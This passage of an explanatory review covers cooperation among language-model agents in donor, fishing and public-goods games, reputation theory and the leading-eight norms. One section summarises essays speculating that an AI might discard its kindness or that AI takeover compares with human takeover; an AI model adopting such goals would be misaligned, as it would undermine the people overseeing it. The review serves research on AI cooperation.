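# Reputation and Cooperation in Populations of Language Model Agents

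## The games, the agents and the question of where cooperation comes from

Researchers study cooperation among AI systems by having groups of language model agents play simple economic games. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. An agent is a language model given a role, some information about its situation and a choice to make, usually many times. The games are social dilemmas, in which each agent does better by being selfish, but all do better if all cooperate than if all are selfish. In some experiments the agents began cooperating and continued, often with the help of reputation, which is information about how an agent has treated others. In other experiments cooperation broke down quickly, sometimes under the same rules but with a different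 model.

How to interpret such a result depends on where the cooperation came from. Developers train their models to be helpful and considerate, so an agent may enter the game already inclined to share. Cooperation that a model brings from its training, before it has interacted with anyone, is inherited prosociality. Emergent prosociality is cooperation that agents with no such inclination might still reach by reacting to one another, by learning from one another, or because selfish agents did badly and dropped out. Inherited cooperation should carry over to new settings but may change when the developer releases the next model, while emergent cooperation depends on the setting in which the agents meet.

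### Agents and populations

To run an agent in these experiments, a program sends a language model a block of text, the prompt, and reads the reply. The model keeps nothing between calls, so an agent "remembers" only what the program puts back into the prompt. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used three kinds of prompt. A system prompt sets out the rules and the goal, which is to finish with as many units of a resource as possible. A strategy prompt has the agent write down in one sentence how it intends to play. A donation prompt, sent in every round in which the agent must give or withhold, repeats that strategy, adds the partner's wealth and recent conduct, and asks how much to give.

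In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), agents harvest from a shared resource, see what everyone else took, and then discuss it in ordinary language before the next harvest. All of them receive the same instructions, which the researchers worded to avoid pushing them towards either greed or restraint.

A population here is usually a set of copies of one model. Vallinder and Hughes used twelve. The copies differ because they have different prompts and histories, and because the program picks the model's words partly at random, so one prompt can yield twelve different strategies. This setup is cheap to run and easy to analyse, but because every copy has the same training, what looks like a norm of the group may be a habit of the one model. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that when copies of a model play only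 one another, agents that weigh the stakes and agents that follow a fixed rule can produce the same record of play. Vallinder and Hughes expect that real deployments will far more often mix different models.

### Three games

In the donor game, experimenters pair agents at random and make one the donor and the other the recipient. The donor can either give up something so that the recipient gains more than the donor loses, or do nothing. In Vallinder and Hughes's version, each agent starts with 10 units and the donor chooses how many to give up. The recipient receives twice that number, and the roles alternate from round to round.

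*Example: if every donor gives 5 units, an agent that donates once and receives once ends with 10 − 5 + 10 = 15.*
*An agent that keeps its 5 units but still receives the usual gift ends with 20; if nobody gives, everyone stays at 10.*

A common-pool resource is a shared stock that regrows unless the group takes too much. The best-known version for language models is the fishing lake of Piatti and colleagues, which holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit, but a stock below 5 tons never recovers.

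*Example: five fishers who take 10 tons each leave 50, which doubles back to 100, so over twelve months each can land 120 tons.*
*If they empty the lake in the first month, each ends with 20.*

A fisher who takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each doubles its own catch, but all five share the loss from the smaller stock the following month. Unlike in the donor game, even a purely selfish fisher has reason to hold back if it expects to fish the lake again next month. A collapse may therefore come from poor foresight as well as from greed.

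In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a pool. The experimenters multiply the pool and share it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing.

*Example: four players with 10 units each put everything into a pool that doubles, and each receives 80 / 4 = 20.*
*If one of them keeps its 10, the pool pays out 60 / 4 = 15 to each, so the contributors end with 15 and the free rider with 25.*

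The incentive to contribute depends on the marginal per-capita return, α = r / n, where r is the multiplier and n is the number of players. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) varies α in its experiments. In the example, α is 2 / 4 = 0.5, so a player that contributes one unit gets half a unit back, and its private cost, 1 − α, is also half a unit. When α is below 1, a player earns the most in any single round by keeping its money, but as long as r is above 1, the group earns more if everyone contributes than if everyone keeps.

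### Direct and indirect reciprocity

Repeated play gives a selfish agent a reason to cooperate that a single round does not. With direct reciprocity, an agent helps another because the recipient may help it back. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives the example of a supplier who provides reliable service to keep a valuable buyer. With indirect reciprocity, an agent helps because a good reputation brings help from third parties, as when a seller in an online marketplace treats one customer well so that later customers will see good ratings. Nowak and Sigmund's *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998) showed that natural selection can favour this kind of help even if the same two individuals never meet again. Their measure of reputation, the image score, rises when an agent helps and falls when it refuses, whoever the recipient was.

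Experiments need to separate reputation from direct reciprocity. In the fishing game, the same five agents meet every month, so an agent that limits its catch may be repaying its neighbours directly. Vallinder and Hughes ruled this out by pairing agents so that none ever met a former partner again. They also withheld the number of rounds, so that agents could not plan to stop giving at the end. The donor saw a short record, going back at most three rounds: how much the recipient gave when it was last a donor, how much that recipient's partner had given before, and so on. An agent that gives more to generous partners than to stingy ones in this game is therefore responding to reputation.

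### Why the origin of cooperation is in dispute

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, made the sceptical case in a 2022 essay, *Niceness is unnatural*. Soares argues that humans are kind because kind ancestors had more children, presumably by winning allies and trust, and that the form this kindness took depended on details of their environment and of the human brain. An AI with a different architecture and training would probably respond to similar pressures in some other way, and might discard whatever kindness it had once it reflected on its own goals. In the comments, one reader replied that engineers could copy the machinery behind human social instincts without repeating the evolution that produced it, and another preferred the word "contingent" to "unnatural".

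Tom Davidson's 2025 essay *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argues nearly the reverse, that evolution often rewarded selfishness, whereas developers reward their models for being nice and helpful. Davidson worries, though, that future training will consist mostly of automatically scored tasks, which reward success more than kindness. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, populations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew more generous over ten generations, and others have cited this as evidence of cooperative AI. The Decoder did so in an article titled *Anthropic's Claude AI cooperates better than OpenAI and Google models, study finds*. A commenter on Davidson's essay gave the result as one reason to guess that Claude is more altruistic than the median person in the West, but noted that the models had nothing of their own at stake.

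The donor game bears on this dispute less directly than the headline suggests. Soares lists a reputation for honesty among the things that could serve the same function as kindness in an agent that has none. The sceptical view is therefore compatible with a population that cooperates because a good reputation benefits its members. A sceptic would find it harder to explain cooperation that persists when agents have nothing to gain and no reputation to protect, though even that would not show how a much more capable system would behave.

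### Four possible sources

The earliest possible source of cooperation is pretraining text. A base model, which is trained only to predict text, is trained on many accounts of people sharing, keeping promises and punishing cheats, along with a good deal of game theory. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) suggests that models may absorb social heuristics from such text, although it also describes much of their cooperation as a product of interaction. Familiarity with a particular game could matter too. Vallinder and Hughes caution that a game may be over-represented in one model's training data and under-represented in another's.

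Post-training is the later training, on demonstrations, preferences or rewards, that turns a base model into an assistant. It could make the model more or less generous. To separate its effects from those of pretraining, researchers need the same model at several stages. Liu and colleagues could make this comparison only because the developers of seven model families had released the intermediate versions. Outsiders can test only the finished version of most commercial models. Because pretraining and post-training both happen before the agent interacts with anyone, cooperation that comes from either counts as inherited.

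Cooperation can also come from the prompt, which the experimenters write. Huynh and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt's wording in a game about a shared danger. Their standard prompt called the pool of contributions a "climate account", said that the group "must" reach its target and hinted twice at an equal split. When they replaced the loaded words with neutral ones, the models still contributed. When they added that nothing mattered to the player except its own final cash payoff, most models contributed less in the condition where contributing could not be profitable. Cooperation that depends on the wording is not emergent, and it is inherited only in the indirect sense that the model has learned how to respond to a word like "must".

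The remaining source of cooperation is interaction within the population, and cooperation that arises this way counts as emergent. It can arise within a single game, when agents respond to generosity with generosity, or across generations. A generation is one complete game, after which new agents replace the low scorers and learn from the survivors. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, each generation lasts twelve rounds. The richer half of the population then survives, and each new agent reads the survivors' strategies and final scores before writing its own strategy.

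### What each view predicts

If cooperation is inherited, it should appear in the first round. A donor in the opening round of the donor game knows nothing about its partner, so its gift reflects only the model and the prompt. This is true only in the first generation, because agents who join later have already read other agents' strategies. An opening gift is also ambiguous, because a calculating agent might give to build its own reputation.

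A stricter test is whether models still cooperate when cooperation brings no benefit. Huynh and colleagues gave each of six players 40 units and let them contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the pool missed its target of 120, a catastrophe destroyed all remaining savings with probability p. At p = 0 there is no catastrophe to prevent, so contributing helps neither the player nor the group. Four of the five commercial models contributed anyway. When asked separately which choice had the higher expected payoff, several answered correctly at both low and high risk, but their contributions hardly changed between the two. The researchers call this behaviour a default, and it is what we would expect if the models' cooperation were inherited.

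Current models do not show this default in every game. *CoopEval*, a benchmark presented in 2026, found that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas they play only once. Tewolde, who led the work, reports an average performance of 0.072 on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. Models may cooperate more in the catastrophe game because it has an obvious fair share, 2 units per round, which a model can settle on without any concern for the others. A model's behavior in one game is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

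Cooperation inherited from training should also vary little between runs, since the same model starts with the same dispositions each time. If five runs with the same model and prompts end with very different levels of cooperation, something that happened during the runs must have mattered. Vallinder and Hughes saw such differences, and suspect that small variations in the first generation's strategies decided the outcome. If so, training would set the initial tendency to cooperate, and interaction would strengthen it or let it decline.

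Emergent cooperation, by contrast, should grow over time. But growth is not sufficient evidence of emergence, because copying alone can produce it. A model may change inherited strategies in the same direction each time it rewrites them, a tendency known as mutation bias. If Claude's rewrites tend to make strategies more generous, donations will rise from one generation to the next even if generous agents gain nothing by it. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility and say their design cannot exclude it.

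*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check whether selection caused an improvement. Its agents solved arithmetic problems. In one market, wrong answers cost them money, and newcomers with reworded copies of successful agents' prompts replaced bankrupt agents. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a neutral condition, the researchers chose at random which agents to remove and which prompts to copy, so success made no difference. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, that rise could be due to chance, but anyone who had seen only the market would have credited its whole improvement to selection. The fair comparison is between 94% and 67%. The equivalent test for the donor game would be to choose the survivors at random and see whether donations still rise.

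Finally, if emergent cooperation rests on reputation, it should weaken when the agents have less information about one another. Vallinder and Hughes shortened the trace from three rounds to one, and cooperation among the Claude agents increased by less. This fits a reputation-based explanation, but the habit of rewarding generous partners may itself come from training, in which case the agents inherit the rule and their interaction determines only how much cooperation results. A longer trace also shows a donor more examples of what others in the group usually give, so it could raise donations by providing a figure to imitate.

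## Theory: when reputation can sustain cooperation

Biologists developed the mathematical theory of indirect reciprocity to explain why strangers help each other. It gives exact conditions under which reputation can sustain cooperation, covering how widely reputations must be known, how patient the players must be, and how they should judge one another's refusals to help.

### Image scoring

In the donor game that Nowak and Sigmund simulated, roles are assigned at random. A donor who helps loses c, and the recipient gains a larger benefit b. Each player's image score starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Each player has a threshold k and helps anyone whose score is at least k. After each generation, players leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. One simulation had 100 players, b = 1, c = 0.1 and an average of only 2.5 interactions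 per player per generation. It began with a random mix of thresholds, and after 166 generations every player used k = 0, which means helping anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused, including newcomers.

To find out when such a strategy can survive, Nowak and Sigmund simplified the model. A player now has a good score if it helped the last time it was a donor, and a bad score if it refused. Defectors never help. Discriminators help everyone except recipients they know have a bad score, and they know any given recipient's score with probability q.

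Suppose nearly everyone is a discriminator, and one donor considers refusing. Refusal saves c but leaves the donor with a bad score. On average, the donor will be a recipient once before it next has a chance to repair that score, and the other player will then know about the refusal with probability q and withhold b. The expected loss is qb, so helping pays if

qb > c, or equivalently q > c / b.

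*Example: helping costs 5 units and gives the recipient 10, as when a donor game doubles a gift of 5.*
*If 80% of donors know the recipient's score, refusing saves 5 and costs 0.8 × 10 = 8. If only 40% know it, refusing costs 4 and the free rider comes out ahead.*

This assumes that the game goes on for a long time. If another round follows with probability w, the expected loss L from one refusal satisfies L = w × ½ × (qb + L), because the player loses qb if there is another round and it is the recipient, and it then still has its bad score. Solving for L gives wqb / (2 − w), which exceeds c only if the average number of rounds, 1 / (1 − w), is greater than (qb + c) / (qb − c). Nowak and Sigmund derived the same condition by comparing the total earnings of the two types. In the example, the game must last more than 4.3 rounds on average if q is 0.8, and more than 11 if q is 0.6. With the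 lower ratio of c to b in their simulation and full information, an average of 1.2 rounds is enough.

Cooperation was harder to maintain in larger populations because a smaller fraction of the players saw each interaction. In simulations where about ten random onlookers saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100.

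Discriminators must also be common enough at the start. A lone discriminator among defectors gives at first and gets nothing back. In a population of discriminators and defectors where everyone both gives and receives in each round, the share of discriminators needed approaches c / b as the game gets longer. This is half the population if a gift is worth twice as much to the recipient as the giver gives up. Reputation can therefore maintain cooperation more easily than it can start it. For language models, training might supply the initial share. If most agents are already inclined to reward generous partners, the population starts above the threshold, and its cooperation comes partly from training even though reputation sustains it.

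### Why image scoring breaks down

A discriminator that refuses to help a defector loses its good score, just as the defector did. With the numbers above and q = 0.8, refusing saves it 5 units but loses it 8 in expected help, so it would have done better to help the defector. This is true whenever qb > c, which is also the condition that makes it profitable to help good recipients. Under that condition, no agent has a selfish reason to punish defectors.

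Players that help everyone are second-order free riders, because they cooperate but leave it to others to refuse defectors, and so avoid the losses that punishing brings. When there are no defectors left, nobody has a bad score, so discriminators also help everyone and earn the same as unconditional helpers. Selection then favours neither type, and the share of unconditional helpers can drift upwards by chance until defectors have enough victims to return. With mutation added, Nowak and Sigmund's simulations cycled endlessly from discriminators to unconditional helpers to defectors and back. When they left out unconditional helpers, cooperation lasted much longer.

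Frequent invasions by defectors can therefore protect cooperation. In a two-round version of the game with b = 1 and c = 0.1, defectors fail immediately if discriminators make up more than 20% of an otherwise cooperative population. If the share is between 11% and 20%, defectors spread at first by exploiting the unconditional helpers, but this raises the share of discriminators until the defectors die out. Defectors take over only if the share is below 11%. Regular invasions restore the discriminators' share before it can drift that low. A group of agents that has never met a defector may therefore be vulnerable to one, even if its members have always cooperated.

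### The eight stable norms

The remedy is to judge a refusal by who was refused. The economist Robert Sugden described such a rule, called standing, in 1986. Under this rule, players lose their good standing if they refuse someone in good standing, but not if they refuse someone who has lost it. In papers published in 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that sustain cooperation, assuming that every player is either good or bad and that everyone agrees on who is which.

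A social norm in this model has two parts. The assessment rule gives the donor's new reputation for each combination of the donor's old reputation, the recipient's reputation and the donor's action, so it has eight entries. The action rule determines whether the donor helps for each pair of reputations, so it has four. Since each of the twelve entries can take two values, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible norms. Only eight, now called the leading eight, produce nearly full cooperation and resist invasion by any rare alternative strategy when players occasionally make mistakes.

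Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list all eight norms, which agree on most of their entries:

| Donor | Recipient | What the donor should do | Reputation after helping | Reputation after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | Varies | Good |
| Bad | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
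| Bad | Bad | Varies | Varies | Varies |

Three assessments can each take two values, which gives the eight norms. In the last row, the assessments determine the action. A bad donor should help a bad recipient only if helping would restore the donor's reputation and refusing would not.

A donor should help, according to the general condition that Glynatsi and colleagues prove, if the resulting improvement in its chance of a good reputation, multiplied by the value of a good reputation, exceeds c. Under the leading eight, when errors are rare, a good reputation is worth exactly b, the value of one extra gift. With c = 5 and b = 10, the cases work out as follows:

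- A good donor meets a good recipient. Refusing would save 5 and forfeit a reputation worth 10, so the donor helps.
- A good donor meets a bad recipient. Refusing saves 5 and leaves the donor's reputation intact. Helping would cost 5 and earn nothing, and under four of the norms it would also make the donor bad. The donor refuses.
- A bad donor meets a good recipient. Helping costs 5 and restores a reputation worth 10, so the donor helps. A player that has made a mistake can recover in this way.
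- A bad donor meets a bad recipient. What pays depends on the norm, but such meetings are rare when almost everyone is good.

Image scoring differs in the second case, where it gives the refuser a bad reputation. When players can refuse to help a bad player without harming their own reputation, unconditional helpers no longer have an advantage. Mistakes keep producing a few bad players, and an unconditional helper loses 5 units each time it helps one, while a discriminator keeps them. Selection therefore works against unconditional helpers, who are second-order free riders, and the leading eight are stable for any b greater than c.

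### Errors and disagreements

That result holds when errors are rare. For larger error rates, Glynatsi and colleagues work out the condition for Stern Judging, the member of the eight under which helping a bad player is always bad and refusing one is always good:

b / c > 1 / [(1 − ε)(1 − e)(1 − 2μ)]

Here ε is the chance that a refusal is mistaken for help, e is the chance that a donor fails to carry out help it intended, and μ is the chance that observers assign the wrong reputation. If all three are 10%, the benefit must be at least 1.54 times the cost. If all three are 20%, it must be at least 2.6 times the cost, so a game that only doubles gifts cannot sustain cooperation. Agents that misread the record of play, or misjudge what it means, would therefore need a higher ratio of benefit to cost to keep cooperating.

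The leading eight also depend on everyone agreeing about reputations. If each player keeps its own list, one error can spread. If two observers disagree about whether a recipient is good, then under Stern Judging they will also disagree about the donor, whether the donor helps or refuses. Under Simple Standing, another of the eight, every act of help earns a good reputation, so the observers will disagree only if the donor refuses. This is consistent with *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023), which reports that Simple Standing can remain stable when players judge privately and make errors, but Stern Judging cannot. Replacing the labels "good" and "bad" with a graded score can also reduce the damage from private judgments, according to *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* (2023).

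### Patience and the last round

The players in these evolutionary models do not plan, but a language model can reason about future rounds, so we also need to know what a selfish planner would do. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a donor game in which players alternate between giving and receiving and no pair ever meets twice. A unit received in the next round is worth γ units now, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient players.

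Suppose that everyone sees every action, and that everyone helps until the first refusal, after which nobody helps again. A donor that helps pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. The value of this stream is

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²).

A donor that refuses gets 0 in this round and every later one. Helping is at least as good if γb ≥ c, that is, if γ ≥ c / b.

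*Example: with c = 5 and b = 10, the discount factor must be at least 0.5.*
*At γ = 0.9, continuing to cooperate is worth (9 − 5) / (1 − 0.81), or about 21 units. At γ = 0.4 it is worth about −1.2, so the donor refuses.*

This condition has the same form as Nowak and Sigmund's, with patience in place of knowledge. When both are limited, their effects multiply. If donors look only at a recipient's last act and know it with probability q, one refusal reduces the donor's discounted expected payoff from the next round by γqb. With γ and q both at 0.7, the loss in the example is 0.49 × 10 = 4.9, slightly less than the 5 units saved by refusing. Cooperation therefore fails, although it would hold if either γ or q were 1.

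A known last round removes the incentive to help, even if the players are very patient and have full information about everyone's past. In the last round, helping costs c and no later partner can reward it, so a selfish donor refuses. In the round before, the donor knows that everyone will refuse in the last round whatever it does now, so it refuses too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so a selfish donor never helps.

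Zhu and colleagues describe Vallinder and Hughes's game as having a finite length, so that cooperation is not an equilibrium. But the proof of this requires the players to know which round is the last, and Vallinder and Hughes did not tell their agents. An agent that thinks another round is likely has much the same reason to help as a patient agent in an endless game.

Reputation cannot sustain cooperation, even in an endless game, if only the recipient sees what the donor did and the two never meet again. No future partner can respond to the donor's choice, so the donor's later income is the same whether it helps or refuses. Refusing therefore leaves the donor better off by exactly c, the cost of helping. In Nowak and Sigmund's terms, q, the probability of knowing a partner's reputation, is zero.

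Gossip can restore the missing information. In Zhu and colleagues' model, the recipient sends a public message about the donor after each round. If the messages are truthful and donors act on them, cooperation is again possible when γ ≥ c / b. Recipients have no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth, because their own treatment depends on what they did as donors.

The strategy that Zhu and colleagues use for this proof permanently withholds help from anyone reported to have refused to help, including a donor that rightly refused a known defector. That donor would do better to help the defector and keep its record clean, as under image scoring. Gossip therefore needs to distinguish justified from unjustified refusals, as the leading eight do, and a message in ordinary language can convey this distinction more easily than a bare label can.

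Even with gossip, universal defection remains an equilibrium. If donors ignore what others report, a good report brings no benefit, so no donor will help someone in order to earn one. The same happens if all the reports are false. The later experiments with gossiping agents test whether language models avoid this outcome.

### What people do

Human players respond to reputation. *Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000) tested 79 Swiss students in eight groups of nine or ten. Giving cost the donor 2 Swiss francs and brought the recipient 4, the same ratio of cost to benefit as in the language model donor game. Each student had six chances to give over six rounds. The students played under pseudonyms, knew that direct reciprocity was impossible, and could see all of a recipient's earlier decisions before choosing. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who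 got money had higher average image scores than those who got nothing.

*Cooperation through Image Scoring* (2020) replicated this result with 60 participants in London. Recipients who got a donation had image scores that averaged 0.92 points above the mean for their group and round, while those who were turned down averaged 0.46 below it. However, the experiment did not show that players profit from a good reputation. People who donated more often ended with less money, and a player's final image score had no significant relation to income. Chance explains part of this, because the computer gave some players more turns as donor than others. Twelve rounds may also have been too few for a good reputation to bring a return.

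People also seem to use image scoring, the rule that theorists consider inferior. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes a later experiment with 23 groups, each containing six ordinary participants and one player secretly instructed always to refuse. Under a standing rule, nobody should punish a donor for turning that player away, but others refused such donors almost as often as image scoring predicts. Milinski's explanation is that standing requires too much information. To decide whether a refusal was justified, an observer has to know the recipient's reputation at the time, which depends on whether the recipient's own earlier refusals were justified, and so on. One missing record can make this impossible to determine, whereas a running score of +15 is still clearly positive if a few acts are missing. However, the London replication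 cites an early study that found evidence for standing.

Another experiment that Milinski describes fits the argument about the last round. Groups of six alternated between a public goods game and an indirect reciprocity game, keeping the same pseudonyms in both, and contributions to the public good stayed high. When the experimenters announced after round 16 that only public goods rounds would follow, contributions collapsed. The players had evidently been contributing largely to protect a reputation they could use in the other game.

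### Groups larger than two

In a donation game, a donor can refuse to help a defector without hurting anyone else. In a public goods game, a player can withhold from a free rider only by withholding from the whole group, because the pool is shared equally. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to public goods games. In its model, three randomly chosen players each contribute either 1 unit or nothing, and the total is multiplied by R. Each player has a good or bad reputation that everyone knows, and a player's choice can depend on its own reputation and on how many of its two partners are good.

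With R = 2 and error rates of 2%, Wei and colleagues found 656 stable combinations of a norm and a cooperative strategy. The number fell as cooperation became less profitable, to 250 at R = 1.5 and 128 at R = 1.1. These 128 share a core that the researchers summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player should contribute if both partners are good, and a good player should stop contributing if one of them is bad. This core fixes five of the twelve entries in the assessment rule. The other seven can take either value, which gives 2⁷ = 128 norms. These norms sustain more than 90% of the payoff from full cooperation. For groups of two, the principle reduces to the leading eight.

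If good players kept contributing despite a bad partner, free riders would collect their share whenever they were in the minority, and so they would spread. If good players instead stop at the first bad partner, free riders stay rare, and groups with two bad members hardly ever occur. The rules for those groups then matter little, which is why they can vary so much among the 128 norms.

In groups, unlike in pairs, the final share of good players can also depend on the initial share. With three players, 12 of the 128 combinations have two possible end states, one with mostly good reputations and one in which almost everyone is bad, separated by a tipping point. Under some of these norms, bad players can regain a good reputation only by cooperating in a group that contains a good player, and below the tipping point there are too few good players for this to happen often. Under the strictest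 norms, bad players can recover only through someone else's mistake. The bad end state disappears if observers are not much more likely to mistakenly label a player bad than to mistakenly label one good, so some mistaken good labels can help a group recover.

Wei and colleagues analyse groups of three and four, and the principle is likely to be harder to satisfy in larger ones. If 95% of players are good, two random partners are both good 90% of the time, but nine are all good only 63% of the time. A rule of cooperating only when every partner is good would then often interrupt cooperation among players who had done nothing wrong.

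### From stable norms to actual models

These conditions concern whether cooperation can last once it is common, not whether a population will reach it. Universal defection is stable under every norm that Glynatsi and colleagues consider, because a good reputation has no value where nobody helps. The same payoffs and information can therefore support either cooperation or defection, depending on the players' initial strategies. In an evolutionary model, new strategies appear by random mutation, whereas language models write theirs based on their training and the prompt. The strategies they wrote in the donor game need not resemble any of the leading eight.

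In theory, experimenters can remove the benefit of cooperating by lowering the discount factor below c / b, hiding the donor's action or announcing the last round. An agent that helps only for its reputation should then stop helping. Even if it does, this doesn't prove that its cooperation emerged from interaction. Textbooks commonly cover backward induction and the donor game, so the model may have learned from its training text when a selfish player should refuse.

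## Tests of how single models judge and treat reputations

Researchers can test a single model for the components of indirect reciprocity before it has interacted with any other agent. They can ask the model to judge someone who refused to help, or tell it a partner's reputation and see whether it cooperates. Its answers can come only from its training or the prompt.

*Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (Leng and Yuan, 2023) was an early test of indirect reciprocity in GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It adapted laboratory experiments on people to test whether GPT-4 would help others in order to earn a reputation, and whether it would pass on help to a third party after receiving it. GPT-4 showed a tendency towards indirect reciprocity, but it rewarded cooperative behaviour less than people typically do and retaliated strongly against behaviour it classed as uncooperative.

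### Extracting a norm from a model's verdicts

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) turned models' moral verdicts into the kind of norms that theorists study. They tested 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and several versions of Meta's Llama. Newer models have superseded all of these.

Each prompt contains a short story. For example, the model reads that it previously formed a bad opinion of Mei, that Mei now asks Wei for money, and that Wei decides not to help. It must then say whether its opinion of Wei is "good" or "bad". The researchers combined five wordings, nine contexts, 240 ordered pairs of names, two reputations for the recipient and two actions by the donor, which gives 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 for each combination of reputation and action. For each combination, they treat the share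 of "good" answers as the probability that a donor who takes that action toward a recipient with that reputation gets a good reputation.

*Example: GPT-4o's verdicts on donors who refused a bad recipient averaged 0.685.*
*Its norm therefore gives such donors a good reputation 68.5% of the time.*

Four of these probabilities make up a norm. The table compares some of the results with four norms from the theory. Under one of these norms, Shunning, the only approved action is helping a good recipient.

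| Norm or model | Helped a good recipient | Refused a good recipient | Helped a bad recipient | Refused a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Simple Standing | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stern Judging | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shunning | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 15% | 100% | 62% |
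| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% |

All the models except Llama 2 7B, which approved of nearly everything, judged that helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad. They differed more on bad recipients. Most approved of helping them, but only ten of the 21, including Llama 2 7B, approved more than half the time when a bad recipient was refused. In most model families, newer and larger versions moved from image scoring towards Simple Standing, which excuses refusing a bad recipient. The two Claude models had very different norms, even though they come from the same developer.

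The comparison with the eight stable norms depends mainly on the last column, where they differ from image scoring. Pires and colleagues' stories leave out the donor's own earlier reputation, and only two of the eight norms, Simple Standing and Stern Judging, can be applied without it. Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging, and GPT-4o was closer to Simple Standing than to image scoring. These prompts cannot test whether any model would follow one of the other six.

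The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so an intermediate figure such as 69% reflects differences between the stories rather than random choice. Models were almost 40% less likely to excuse the refusal of a bad recipient when the story named a concrete need and spelled out the costs and benefits than when the request was vague. Changing the names to suggest another gender or region moved the averages by up to almost 10%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 also often declined to give a verdict, mostly when the donor had not helped. The averages leave these cases out, so the two models' figures for donors who refused cover only the stories they judged.

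### Which norms would sustain cooperation

Pires and colleagues then asked what would happen to human cooperation if everyone adopted a model's verdicts. In their simulation, each of the 100 players always helps, never helps, or helps only those with a good reputation. A donor who helps loses one unit, and the recipient gains five. After each interaction, all the other players consult the language model and adopt its verdict on the donor. Players tend to copy others who earn more, and occasionally switch strategy at random. The researchers measured how often donors help in the long run.

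When everyone agrees on each player's reputation, donors help about 96% of the time under Stern Judging, 75% under Simple Standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under Shunning. Stern Judging probably does best because it gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a bad player, which stops unconditional helpers from spreading. Most of the models' norms fell between image scoring and Simple Standing, so they would sustain cooperation at 50–75%. Only Llama 3.3 70B's norm came near the maximum cooperation rate. GPT-4o's norm did worse than its similarity to Simple Standing would suggest, because it sometimes gave a good reputation to donors who refused to help good recipients, which protects defectors.

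The ranking reverses when each player keeps a private list of reputations instead of sharing one. Llama 3.3 70B's norm then produces almost no cooperation, as the theory predicts for a norm close to Stern Judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to image scoring, still sustains moderate cooperation because it takes little account of the recipient.

The researchers also added one of four instructions to the prompts for four of the models. In one, they told the models that the verdict could influence other people's choices and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. This shifted all four models towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of refusing to help a bad recipient fell from 70% to 44%, while its approval of helping one rose from 62% to 87%. With shared reputations, image scoring sustains less cooperation than either of the stable norms, so the models moved towards a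 rule poorly suited to the stated goal. Another instruction, to reward cooperation and discourage defection, made all four models judge refusals to help bad recipients more harshly.

The other two instructions had less predictable effects. Asking what the model would have done in the donor's place raised Phi-4's approval of donors who refused to help bad recipients from 53% to 84%, but made Llama 3.1 8B harsher even towards donors who had helped. Asking what would happen if everyone judged the same way led Llama 3.1 8B to call nearly every donor bad, including 98% of those who had helped a good recipient. None of the four instructions changed Qwen 2.5 7B's judgements much.

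Later models have not clearly continued the move towards Simple Standing. In late 2025, Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge contributions to a three-player public good. Both approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every situation, much as image scoring does. When the prompt described what the leading eight have in common, or explained that withholding can deter free riders, the models more often excused a player for withholding from two bad partners. They seldom excused it when only one partner was bad, the case that matters most for stability in groups.

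This difference from the earlier results may come from the game, since withholding from a group also hurts its good member. The wording may also have mattered. Wei and colleagues replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with "X" and "Y", but their description of X as a choice to "voluntarily shoulder a personal burden" for a shared outcome was not neutral.

### Acting on a reputation

A model that judges by a norm may not act on it. In a set of tests called *SODE* (Social Dynamics Evaluation), Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma themselves. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

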